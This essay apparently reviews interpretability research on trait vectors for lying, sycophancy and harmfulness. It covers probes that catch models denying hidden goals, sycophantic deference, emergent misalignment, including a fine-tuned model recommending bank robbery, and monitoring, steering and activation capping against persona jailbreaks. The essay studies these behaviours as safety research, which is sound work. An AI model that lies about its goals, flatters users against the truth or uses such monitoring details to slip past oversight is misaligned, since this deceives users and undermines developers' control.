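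The same false sentence from a language model could have any of these explanations. Other researchers fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice, and Smith and colleagues think it probably learned a reflex and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. To distinguish strategy from reflex, we need to change what the listener believes and see whether the speaker responds differently. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner is probably following a habit, whereas one with a strategy would try something else. A single transcript can't show this difference, and most deception datasets consist of single transcripts.

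Role-play makes the labels less certain too. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the president. The model answered with stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice, which suggests it was writing fiction rather than trying to deceive a president. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, researchers had difficulty getting it to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

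Smith and colleagues point out that targeting false statements instead of deceptive intent doesn't fully solve these problems. A model can learn to produce a falsehood by reflex, and it is unclear whether a fictional sentence counts as a falsehood. A dataset of "lies" used for an honesty vector may therefore mix intentions, habits and performances, and the average over it could represent something that none of the examples has.

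### The model's belief and a character's belief

People lie when they say something that differs from what they believe, so a model can recognise a user's lie only if it keeps the user's beliefs apart from its own knowledge. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) provided early evidence that models can do this. In one of the paper's stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but misses it in the other, and so still believes the jug contains oat milk when the reader knows it contains almond milk.

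Zhu and colleagues trained probes on Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The probes could identify what was true in the story from many heads. They could not identify Noor's belief from most heads, but they did so with over 80% accuracy from some heads in the middle layers.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses these representations. Without steering, it answered questions about a character's false belief correctly only 33% of the time. Adding a direction for "true for the character, false in fact" raised this to 66%, but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. A random direction left the false-belief score at 33%, and the direction for the character's belief alone did not improve it. The direction that helped seems to represent the disagreement between the two points of view, not just what the character thinks.

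The "self" in this experiment probably isn't the Assistant, despite the paper's title. Zhu and colleagues use an all-knowing observer's view to represent the model's own belief, but that view consists only of the facts of the story. The experiment shows that the model distinguishes those facts from a character's beliefs, but it doesn't show that the model has a separate representation of the Assistant's beliefs.

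In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model's representation of truth changes when the model plays someone else. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and scored statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Fine-tuning the model to play a character raised the scores of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05, even though the model stated them readily. Models fine-tuned to be broadly malicious showed a larger shift, of 0.28, for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities.

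Role-play had some effect, in that false claims the character would accept looked less false than those the character would reject. The results were much the same whether the statement appeared in the user's turn or the Assistant's. The truth direction therefore seems to depend mostly on the statement and little on who makes it, as the general-concept reading predicts, though these results are about truth rather than lying.

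Von Klinski and colleagues found that deception probes are less stable. They gave models 15 roles, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who puts the Earth at the centre of the universe, and defined a lie as anything that contradicts what the default Assistant believes. Most probes separated the role's false answers from the Assistant's true ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the two sets of answers came with different system prompts, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role. When both answers followed the same role's prompt, Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-based probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44, while the role-play version of that probe fell less, from 0.94 to 0.82.

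Such a probe could be tracking the character's beliefs or whether an answer obeys the prompt. To distinguish these, von Klinski and colleagues described a character, Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but is not allowed to say so. Zou's method always ranked the true answer above the one Nora believed, and Goldowsky-Dill's probe did so about 75% of the time. Together with the square-bracket test, this suggests that obedience is the larger problem.

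### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a probe can detect something about the speaker that isn't in the text. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from a dataset in which half contain a statement that contradicts a fact established earlier in the conversation. They then took two versions of the same model, each fine-tuned to have a different hidden goal, and asked both about one of the goals. Both denied having it, but only one was lying. One of the probes distinguished the lie from the true denial with an AUROC of 0.995.

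The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 for only five of the eight fine-tuned models in the study. How readily the models admitted to lying when asked "Did you respond truthfully?" predicted lying about as well as the probe did, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found that a Goldowsky-Dill probe was right only 52% of the time on models trained to lie, where guessing gives 50%. The newer study's larger training set and more complex probe may explain the improvement.

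One of the eight models had a goal that depended on the customer. It steered business customers who asked about computer hardware towards a fictional company, but behaved normally with free users. It denied the goal to both groups. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, and that this persona believes it has no hidden goal.

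If that is right, the belief behind a lie about oneself belongs to the active character rather than the whole network. This is compatible with Sturgeon's result, because the truth of "I have a hidden goal" depends on who is speaking, unlike the truth of "the Earth orbits the Sun". It fits the speaker-relative reading better than the Assistant-specific one, but the evidence is limited because both personas answered as the Assistant and the probe was never tested on a user.

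### A test with somebody else's lie

No published experiment seems to have trained a probe on a model's own lies and then tested it on lies told by the user or by a character. *AgentDecept* (2026) comes closest. It passed transcripts of Gemini's behaviour through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and a probe on that model's activations detected falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification. A probe can therefore detect a lie from the activations of a model that didn't tell it. But transcripts used this way usually put the agent's words in the assistant's turn, so the second model may process them as its own.

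Marks and colleagues found that one internal feature responds both when Claude withholds information and when fictional characters conceal their thoughts, which also suggests that some of the representation is shared. But concealing something isn't the same as lying, and a feature for secrecy could respond in both cases without representing what anybody believes.

A direct test could use one sentence, "The card is a seven", and vary the card and what the speaker saw. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means that the probe reads the statement as more dishonest:

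| Actual card | Card the speaker saw | Statement | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | Seven | True and believed | 0 |
| Queen | Seven, through a mix-up | False but believed | 1 |
| Seven | Queen, through a mix-up | True but disbelieved | 3 |
| Queen | Queen | False and disbelieved | 4 |

We can then separate the effect of falsity from the effect of disbelief:

Falsity: ½[(1 + 4) − (0 + 3)] = 1

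Disbelief: ½[(3 + 4) − (0 + 1)] = 3

This probe would respond mainly to whether the speaker believes the statement. Since the sentence never changes, its wording can't explain the result. A test for intent could have the players agree beforehand that everyone will name the wrong card, so that nobody is deceived. A test for the topic of lying could have an honest narrator report that someone else lied about the card.

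The next step would be a role swap test, in which the Assistant, the user and a character in a story each say the same sentence. If a probe trained on the Assistant's lies responds to all three liars, the honest narrator's report can help distinguish the general-concept reading from the speaker-relative one.

The comparison can't be perfectly even. A model can know that the card is a queen while representing a user who wrongly thinks it is a seven. It can't easily do this for the Assistant, because the Assistant has read the same conversation as the model. The two rows with a mix-up therefore work only for other speakers, or for a character the Assistant plays. The Assistant would also normally write its own lies, while the researchers would write the user's. To rule out authorship as the explanation for any difference, the researchers should test lies they have written into the Assistant's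 turn.

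## Sycophancy and harmfulness: traits that need a listener or a judgment

Lying depends mainly on what the speaker believes, but sycophancy also depends on the listener. "Your poem is wonderful" is sycophantic only if the speaker thinks less of the poem and says this to please the poet. A shared concept of sycophancy would therefore need two roles, one for the flatterer and one for whoever is being flattered. It would have to cover the Assistant flattering a user, a user flattering the Assistant, and a courtier flattering a king.

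Suppose a model reads a story in which a courtier praises a king's terrible poem. If a sycophancy vector encodes the general concept, its projection should rise throughout the episode, even while a blunt narrator is describing it. If the vector is speaker-relative, its projection should rise during the courtier's words but not during the king's reply. If it is Assistant-specific, its projection shouldn't rise at all. If it encodes a way of responding, its projection should change little until the model has to answer someone.

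Nobody seems to have tested these predictions, because researchers usually take sycophancy vectors from the Assistant's answers to users. Their work does address the simpler question of whether the Assistant's own sycophancy is a single trait. If it isn't, there may be no single concept of sycophancy that covers both the Assistant and others.

### Agreement, false agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) compares three behaviours on arithmetic and simple factual questions. In one example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model shows sycophantic agreement if it repeats 5, and genuine agreement if it repeats a user's correct answer of 6. The third behaviour, sycophantic praise, is flattery such as "You are brilliant", which the researchers added to some answers, right or wrong. They used only questions that the model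 answered correctly when no user had given an opinion, so a wrong answer would reflect deference rather than ignorance.

They computed a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour at every layer of Qwen3-30B. In roughly the first ten layers, the vectors for justified and unjustified agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. In these layers the model distinguished agreement from disagreement, but not the two kinds of agreement from each other. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise vector was nearly perpendicular to both agreement vectors at every layer.

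Steering also changed the targeted behaviour with less effect on the others. Averaged over layers, adding the vector for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the rate of the more affected of the other two by 1.0. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where the praise vector changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. It was also weaker on harder questions about common misconceptions, where the vector for sycophantic agreement had 4.5 times as much effect on its target as on any other behaviour.

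These results rule out a single habit of pleasing the user. They are weaker evidence for a distinct representation of sycophancy, because two more ordinary signals could produce the same pattern. In these questions, sycophantic agreement always means repeating something false, and genuine agreement always means repeating something true. Let *a* be a direction for agreeing with the user and *t* a perpendicular direction for saying something true. If all four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, the differences in means are proportional to

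*v*(sycophantic) = *a* − *t* and *v*(genuine) = *a* + *t*

and their cosine similarity is

(|*a*|² − |*t*|²) / (|*a*|² + |*t*|²)

A model's early layers may represent whether the answer matches the user's claim but not yet whether the claim is true. In that case, *t* is short and the cosine is close to 1. The cosine falls to 0.07 when *t* is about 93% as long as *a*. Steering could look selective for the same reason. When the user is wrong, adding *a* − *t* pushes towards agreement and towards falsehood, and both favour the user's wrong answer. When the user is right, the two pushes oppose each other and may leave the answer unchanged.

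Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. If part of its vector represents truth, that part could well apply across speakers, since the truth direction in role-playing models depended mostly on the statement and little on who made it. The tendency to agree could still be specific to the Assistant. It is easier to test whether a praise vector is specific to the Assistant, because a user can also tell the Assistant "You are brilliant." A general praise vector should respond to praise from either speaker, but the experiment included praise only in the model's answers.

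### Giving in on facts and on opinions

Truth can't explain all sycophancy, because people also defer on matters with no correct answer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In the factual conversations, the assistant corrects a user's false claim and the user pushes back. In the opinion conversations, the assistant declines to take sides on a strongly held opinion and the user pushes back. In its next reply, the model either holds its position or gives in. For each model and conversation type, the researchers kept 500 conversations with each outcome.

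They trained a probe and a steering vector on each type and tested them on the other. The probe scores below are AUROCs.

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two steering vectors | +0.84 | −0.11 |
| Probe trained on facts: score on facts, then on opinions | 0.98, 0.91 | 0.91, 0.61 |
| Probe trained on opinions: score on opinions, then on facts | 0.93, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.70 |

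The probe and steering results agree with the cosines, which can mislead on their own. In Gemma, either vector changed either type of sycophancy about equally well. In Llama, the opinion vector moved the rate of opinion sycophancy across a range of 59 percentage points, compared with only 19 for the factual vector. The researchers could lower opinion sycophancy in Llama to 7% with separate vectors without spoiling the answers, but only to 14% with one combined vector.

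Gemma's shared direction fits the response-policy reading well. In both the factual and opinion examples, the model abandons its earlier position under pressure, and the researchers recorded its activity at the end of the reply, after it had done so. A direction for yielding would produce this result without any concept of flattery. Llama may have learned two such policies, one for facts and one for opinions. But each model wrote its own replies, so some of the difference between the models may come from how they give in rather than how they represent giving in.

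People also give in for different reasons. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted a Gemma 2 model to be agreeable out of warmth, desire for approval, or fear of conflict in 948 situations involving social pressure. From layer 14 onward, a linear probe on the model's activations identified the motive every time. A judge model given only the answers identified it 57.8% of the time.

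The system prompts described the motives, so the probe may have detected the prompt rather than a motive. Jain and colleagues also tested the probe without these prompts, letting the situation supply the pressure, and it was still 96.7% accurate. However, a situation that invites flattery also differs in content from one that threatens a quarrel, so the probe may have detected that difference. The three motives shared one dominant direction and differed in smaller components. Removing the directions found for each motive changed the model's output by less than 7%, so the model does not depend on them. The shared direction resembles the general part *s* in Xu and Sun's ethical vectors and should be interpreted with the same caution, because all three prompts asked for a flexible, accommodating character.

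### Doubting roles and loving characters

If sycophancy were a trait that some characters have and others lack, moving the Assistant towards a character who lacks it should make the Assistant less sycophantic. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tried this with role vectors from Lu and colleagues' library. Each vector is the model's average activity while playing a role minus its average activity as the default Assistant, computed without data about sycophancy. For comparison, the researchers also built a sycophancy vector by contrastive activation addition.

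On philosophical questions where the user had stated an opinion, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that matched it:

log *p*(answer that matches the user) − log *p*(other answer)

Vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate lowered this preference in both models. Their average effect was 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. Yet no role vector had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.17 with the purpose-built vector.

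The Qwen result is weaker than its percentage makes it look, because random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy. The three roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, and the purpose-built vector did no better against its own random controls. In Gemma, where random vectors had little effect, the roles' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average.

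Other roles don't fit the idea of a shared trait well. Peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator vectors did not reliably make the models more sycophantic. Adding a scientist or contrarian vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the researchers had to subtract the vector to reduce it. A conference abstract for *Playing Devil's Advocate* concluded that sycophancy is a "persona-level property". The later version drops this for a weaker conclusion that fits the evidence better. It concludes only that the role vectors are geometrically separate from the sycophancy vector, though both may act through the same later steps.

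The steered answers suggest that steering partly changes the model's manner of responding. Unsteered Gemma told a user posing as John Locke that its view of knowledge matched his. With the skeptic vector, it wrote "I must respectfully disagree", but it made the same choice as before when it had to pick between two fixed answers. Steered Qwen used the same phrase to correct a claim that water is an element, which it also corrected without steering. In a small test, steered Qwen still gave the right fact for all eight true claims and all eight false ones, so the vector did not simply make it contradict everyone.

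Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors also affect sycophancy. The "loving" vector was more active where Claude's replies indulged a user's unlikely beliefs than where Claude gently disagreed. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. With "loving" added, Claude told a user whose paintings supposedly predicted disasters that they might have "extraordinary intuition", and asked what they would love to paint next.

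As with blackmail, vectors drawn from fictional characters change what the Assistant does. But the characters behind the "loving" vector are loving rather than sycophantic, and a loving character may tell a friend a painful truth. The vector seems to add warmth towards the listener, which becomes flattery when the listener holds a false belief that the Assistant would otherwise dispute. This is better evidence that the Assistant and the characters share ingredients of sycophancy, such as warmth, than that they share a concept of sycophancy. It also fits the response-policy reading less well than the Gemma and role-vector results do, because the vector changes what Claude endorses as well as its tone.

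### Judging harm and refusing it

"Harmful" can describe a request that a model is judging or a character that wants to hurt people. Refusal is separate from both, since a model can refuse a request it judges harmless. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found different directions for the judgment and the refusal by reading the model's activations at two nearby token positions.

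One position is the last token of the user's request. The other is the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers and just before the model answers. At each position the researchers compared the model's activity on harmful requests it refused with its activity on harmless requests it accepted, then checked which group its mistakes were closer to. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted were closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless ones that it wrongly refused were closer to the other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt the grouping reversed, and the activity reflected whether the model was going to refuse.

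The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions mean different things. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no:

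| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model answer that a cake recipe could cause harm. Adding the refusal direction leaves the answer at "No", which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that it doesn't change the model's judgment of harm. This result alone is weak evidence, because a refusal direction should promote the word "No" whatever the judgment. The bomb request is a better test, because there the refusal direction makes the model deny that a plainly dangerous request could cause harm, which a harmfulness direction would be unlikely to do.

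The refusal direction is therefore the clearest case in this literature of a vector for a way of responding. In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers agreed that the direction may elicit words of refusal rather than make the model decide to decline. The researcher expected that, without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". Refusal directions were also similar across kinds of risk, whereas harmfulness directions varied. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable and uses fine-tuning to link them.

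The harmfulness direction comes from the user's words and concerns the user's request. Adding it makes the Assistant more cautious, whereas the "evil" persona vector, which comes from the Assistant's own wicked answers, makes the Assistant do harm. Since both vectors concern harm but have opposite effects, an active concept of harm is evidently not enough to make the Assistant harmful. The "evil" vector must contain something more, such as information that the speaker intends the harm.

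That comparison is incomplete because a harmful request doesn't always come from a malicious person. A parent may ask about a poison because their child has swallowed it, and a malicious person may ask for a cake recipe. The proper counterpart to the "evil" vector would be a vector for the user's malice, extracted by contrasting malicious and kind users who make the same harmless request.

### A villain's feature in the Assistant

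The best evidence that the Assistant's disposition to harm draws on representations shared between self and others comes from emergent misalignment, the broad malice that training on insecure code or other narrowly bad answers can produce. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

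To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder. This second network has 2.1 million features, each with its own direction, and breaks each activation down into the few that are active. The researchers trained it on the kind of text GPT-4o saw in pretraining. They gave the original and fine-tuned models 44 questions that tend to bring out misconduct, and selected the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most after fine-tuning. They then steered with each of these and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misconduct.

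The researchers call the strongest feature the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misconduct. The size of the increase in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones in the study. The ordinary text that activated it most was mainly quotations from morally questionable characters.

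This is stronger evidence than a persona vector taken from the Assistant's own answers can provide. The autoencoder learned its features from text by and about many kinds of people. The training examples contained bad advice but no villains, and the researchers selected the features for their effect on the Assistant, finding the connection with fiction only afterwards. We would not expect a direction that belonged to the Assistant alone to respond to villains in books.

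In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after bad training. Randomly chosen features that had also shifted in training almost never had this effect. The researchers then searched a million web pages for text that activated the important features and found stories about villains, accounts of domination, and sarcastic commentary.

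Quotations from a villain could match either a general concept of cruelty or a trait of the speaker. But the pages that Vetter and colleagues retrieved also include first-person accounts of abuse, usually written by the victim, and fan sites that describe fictional characters. At least some of the features therefore seem to respond to cruelty as a subject, whoever is speaking. The fan sites are weaker evidence, though, because the results are averages over whole pages and a page about a villain often quotes the villain.

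Models also have more than one direction for evil. Several of the other features Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm, and they affect behavior differently. The toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for satire did lead to factual errors. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

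### Does bad training tie the feature to the Assistant?

A defender of the Assistant-specific reading can accept all this and still argue that the feature is shared only until the bad training ties it to the Assistant. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning takes a persona formed in pretraining and binds it to the Assistant's role.

One of their experiments supports this. They fine-tuned models on the villainous web pages, lightly edited and presented as answers to questions. At most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, up to 10.4% of a model's answers were misaligned, and most remained coherent. Training on text about villains does not seem to be enough without examples of the Assistant answering like one. However, question-and-answer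 pairs based on random pages also produced about 4% misaligned answers in the same model, so the format or the machine-written style accounts for part of the effect.

This kind of binding would change when a direction is active without changing what it represents. In the earlier notation, the trait's general part *t* would become active more often when the Assistant speaks, but the Assistant-specific part *w* could still be zero. The reply holds only if bad training creates a component that other characters lack, or stops the direction from working for them.

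Steering the original GPT-4o makes it malicious, so the direction can control the Assistant before any bad training has linked the two. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives further evidence of this from Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. These differences had similar directions across four unrelated subjects.

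Nadaf then removed those directions from the residual stream throughout training on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model that hadn't been trained on bad advice made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But the removal also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, which may be the only reason it prevented broad misalignment. The model had also already been through ordinary post-training, and the reckless speaker was always the Assistant. Nadaf can therefore show that the structure existed before the training on bad advice, but not that it existed before post-training created the Assistant.

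Two studies suggest that bad training changes the model's picture of everyone else, which shouldn't happen if the training ties malice to the Assistant alone. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) uses a coin flip in the user's message, much like the one where Claude expected the coin to favour a harmless task. Llama 3.1 8B normally has a similar bias. Training on bad advice about extreme sports or finance reversed it, and training on bad medical advice erased it, although none of the training examples involved coins or the user's preferences. The bias shrank sharply in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and only modestly in a 32-billion-parameter one.

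The changed preference therefore shows up in text that belongs to the user, so the change isn't confined to the Assistant's own tokens. This doesn't fully refute the reply, because the Assistant's new preferences could be influencing the model's predictions about the coin, which is the study's interpretation of the result.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested characters other than the Assistant by having models play 100 personas and rate moral statements from 0 to 5. GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code, compared with 48% after training on secure code. The personas also became less consistent, and in a large Qwen model their internal representations varied along fewer dimensions. Training on insecure code evidently affects all the characters a model plays. But characters can become cruder without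 becoming more malicious, so this is stronger evidence of general damage than of every character acquiring the Assistant's malice.

The Assistant can also behave harmfully without describing itself as misaligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. After training on bad financial, medical or sports advice, the models chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. After training on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice, they never chose it, even though they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65% to 97% of the test questions. The model trained on insecure code recognised 97% of its harmless answers as its own, but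 only 14% of its most harmful ones.

Even though a villain might claim to be good, it is unclear why bad financial advice would produce villains who admit to being harmful while bad legal advice produces villains who deny it. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction for describing oneself as harmful in every model. The two directions come from different tasks, which could explain some of the separation. Still, a model can become disposed to harm without coming to represent the Assistant as harmful, much as it can refuse a request without judging it dangerous.

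## What this means for alignment by steering

Developers can use a trait vector to watch for a trait, to suppress it while a model runs, to keep a model from acquiring it in training, or to find the training data that would teach it. Each use can fail in ways that depend on what the vector represents. For a cruelty vector, the four readings imply the following:

| Reading | What a high projection means | What subtracting the vector could cost |
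|---|---|---|
| General-concept | Cruelty is present somewhere in the text | The model gets worse at noticing cruelty in anyone |
| Speaker-relative | The party whose words the monitor is reading is cruel | Little, if developers subtract it only on the Assistant's words |
| Assistant-specific | The Assistant is disposed to be cruel | No loss in judging others |
| Response-policy | A harsh style of answer is likely | Cruel conduct may continue in politer language |

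### Monitoring

Monitoring internal activity is becoming more useful because a model's written reasoning now reveals less of its thinking. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can measure the projection of a model's activations onto a trait vector whether or not the model writes out its reasoning.

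Anthropic used system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it to show that its persona vectors give early warning of the trait. But these prompts changed only how the Assistant was supposed to behave, so a vector for cruelty in anyone could have given the same result as a vector for the Assistant's own cruelty.

In real use, other people's cruelty also appears in the conversation. Suppose a user pastes in 300 tokens of threats that they have received and asks for help, and the Assistant writes a kind reply of 100 tokens. If the projection averages 5 on the threats and 1 on the reply, the average over the conversation is

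(300 × 5 + 100 × 1) / 400 = 4

A monitor with its threshold at 3 would flag a kind Assistant. Reading only the reply and the token just before it would avoid this mistake. This restriction wouldn't help when the Assistant is writing a villain's lines for a novel, because both a general and a speaker-relative vector should be active on those lines. A monitor therefore needs a threshold that accounts for fiction, or a second signal for whether the Assistant is speaking for itself.

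A reading may also reflect the Assistant's response to one message more than any lasting disposition. Lu and colleagues used the content of each user message to predict where the model's next reply would fall on their Assistant Axis, which runs from other characters to the default Assistant. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position. They conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position on the axis, though each message also depends on the conversation that led to it. So a reassuring reading on one reply is weak evidence about how the model will answer a very different message.

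### Suppressing a trait while the model runs

If a deceit vector contains the general concept of deceit, subtracting it could leave the model less able to recognise deceit in others. An assistant that reads a company's email might become more honest but stop noticing scams. This prediction is untested. The closest measurement is Zhao and colleagues' bomb test, but they derived their harmfulness direction from users' requests, and a vector derived from the Assistant's own bad answers might have different effects.

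Worse recognition could also weaken a model's refusals. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary experiments in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 questions with two options each. It got every question right at first, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Steering against that refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

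The researchers did not subtract a trait vector in this experiment. But if subtracting one to make the Assistant less malicious also weakened the features that detect harm, the model would probably start giving correct answers to people who had announced a harmful purpose.

Subtracting the vector only on the Assistant's tokens might limit the damage if models represent the current speaker's traits separately from the other speaker's, as Claude does with emotions.

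Suppressing a trait can also make a model less capable in general. Anthropic fine-tuned models on data that made them evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts, then subtracted the matching vector while the models were running. This reversed much of the change, but could also lower their scores on MMLU, a common test of general capability. MMLU doesn't measure how well a model spots liars, so developers would need to test that separately.

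### Steering during training and screening the data

Anthropic avoided most of this drawback by steering during training instead. In preventative steering, developers add the vector for the bad trait while fine-tuning the model on data that would otherwise teach that trait, then stop adding the vector once training ends. Anthropic compares this method to a vaccine.

To see why it might work, suppose that a dataset would raise a model's projection on the "evil" vector from 1 to 5. Adding 4 units of the vector during training puts the projection at 5 from the start, so the training has no need to change the model's weights in that direction. When the developers remove the added vector, the projection returns to 1. (A real model has many other ways to fit the data, so the result won't be this exact.)

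Anthropic found that the method kept models well behaved on several harmful datasets, with little or no drop in MMLU scores. One of these datasets contained wrong answers to maths questions. Training on it without the added vector made models more evil and sycophantic as well as less accurate.

Preventative steering can work with a vector that isn't specific to the Assistant, as long as the vector supplies the change that training would otherwise make. Emergent misalignment seems to use features for villains in general, so a shared vector could supply that change. But adding a shared vector at every token could make the model represent everyone in the training data as somewhat evil, and the model might learn to discount the signal. It could then underestimate real malice in users once developers stop adding the vector. Developers could test this by asking the model to judge other people before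 and after training.

A related method uses a prompt in place of a vector. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude on well-behaved answers after a system prompt that told it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They report that this reduced misconduct more than the same kind of training without the ruthless prompt. It probably works for a different reason than preventative steering does. In preventative steering the training answers are bad, and the vector already pushes the model toward them, so the model doesn't have to change to produce them. Here the answers are good, so the model has to learn to resist the prompt.

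Trait vectors can also identify harmful data before training. Anthropic researchers gave each training example a "projection difference", an estimate of how much training on it would strengthen a trait. They applied this to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and fine-tuned models on high-scoring, randomly chosen or low-scoring examples. High-scoring examples strengthened the trait more than random ones, and low-scoring examples usually weakened it. The pattern remained after a language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait.

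Some of the flagged examples were not obviously bad. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. In the role-play, the devotion might belong to the character rather than the Assistant. This ambiguity matters less for screening than for monitoring, because developers can train on the flagged data and see how the model changes.

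Ownership could still cause false alarms in other kinds of data. A general cruelty vector would flag a history of a massacre and a villain's monologue, though neither contains a cruel answer from the Assistant. When Vetter and colleagues trained models on web pages about villains, the models gave few misaligned answers. Filtering out all such text might also remove examples that help the model learn to recognise cruelty.

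### Holding the model near the Assistant

Rather than suppress each bad trait, developers can try to keep the model in its default character. Lu and colleagues did this with the Assistant Axis, which they compute as a difference in means:

*v* = (mean activity as the default Assistant) − (mean activity over the other roles)

They left the model alone while its projection on this axis was in the Assistant's normal range, and intervened only when it fell too low. This is activation capping, although here the cap is a minimum. With *v* rescaled to length 1 and a threshold τ, the rule is

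*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. If the projection *h*·*v* is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2*v* and brings the projection up to 5. Ordinary steering would add the same multiple of *v* in both cases.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections over a large set of answers in many roles, which was close to the Assistant's average. Capping a single layer was not enough. The best results came from capping 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, from the middle of the network onwards.

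The study tested the cap on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These told the model to adopt a character likely to help with something harmful. Without the cap, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

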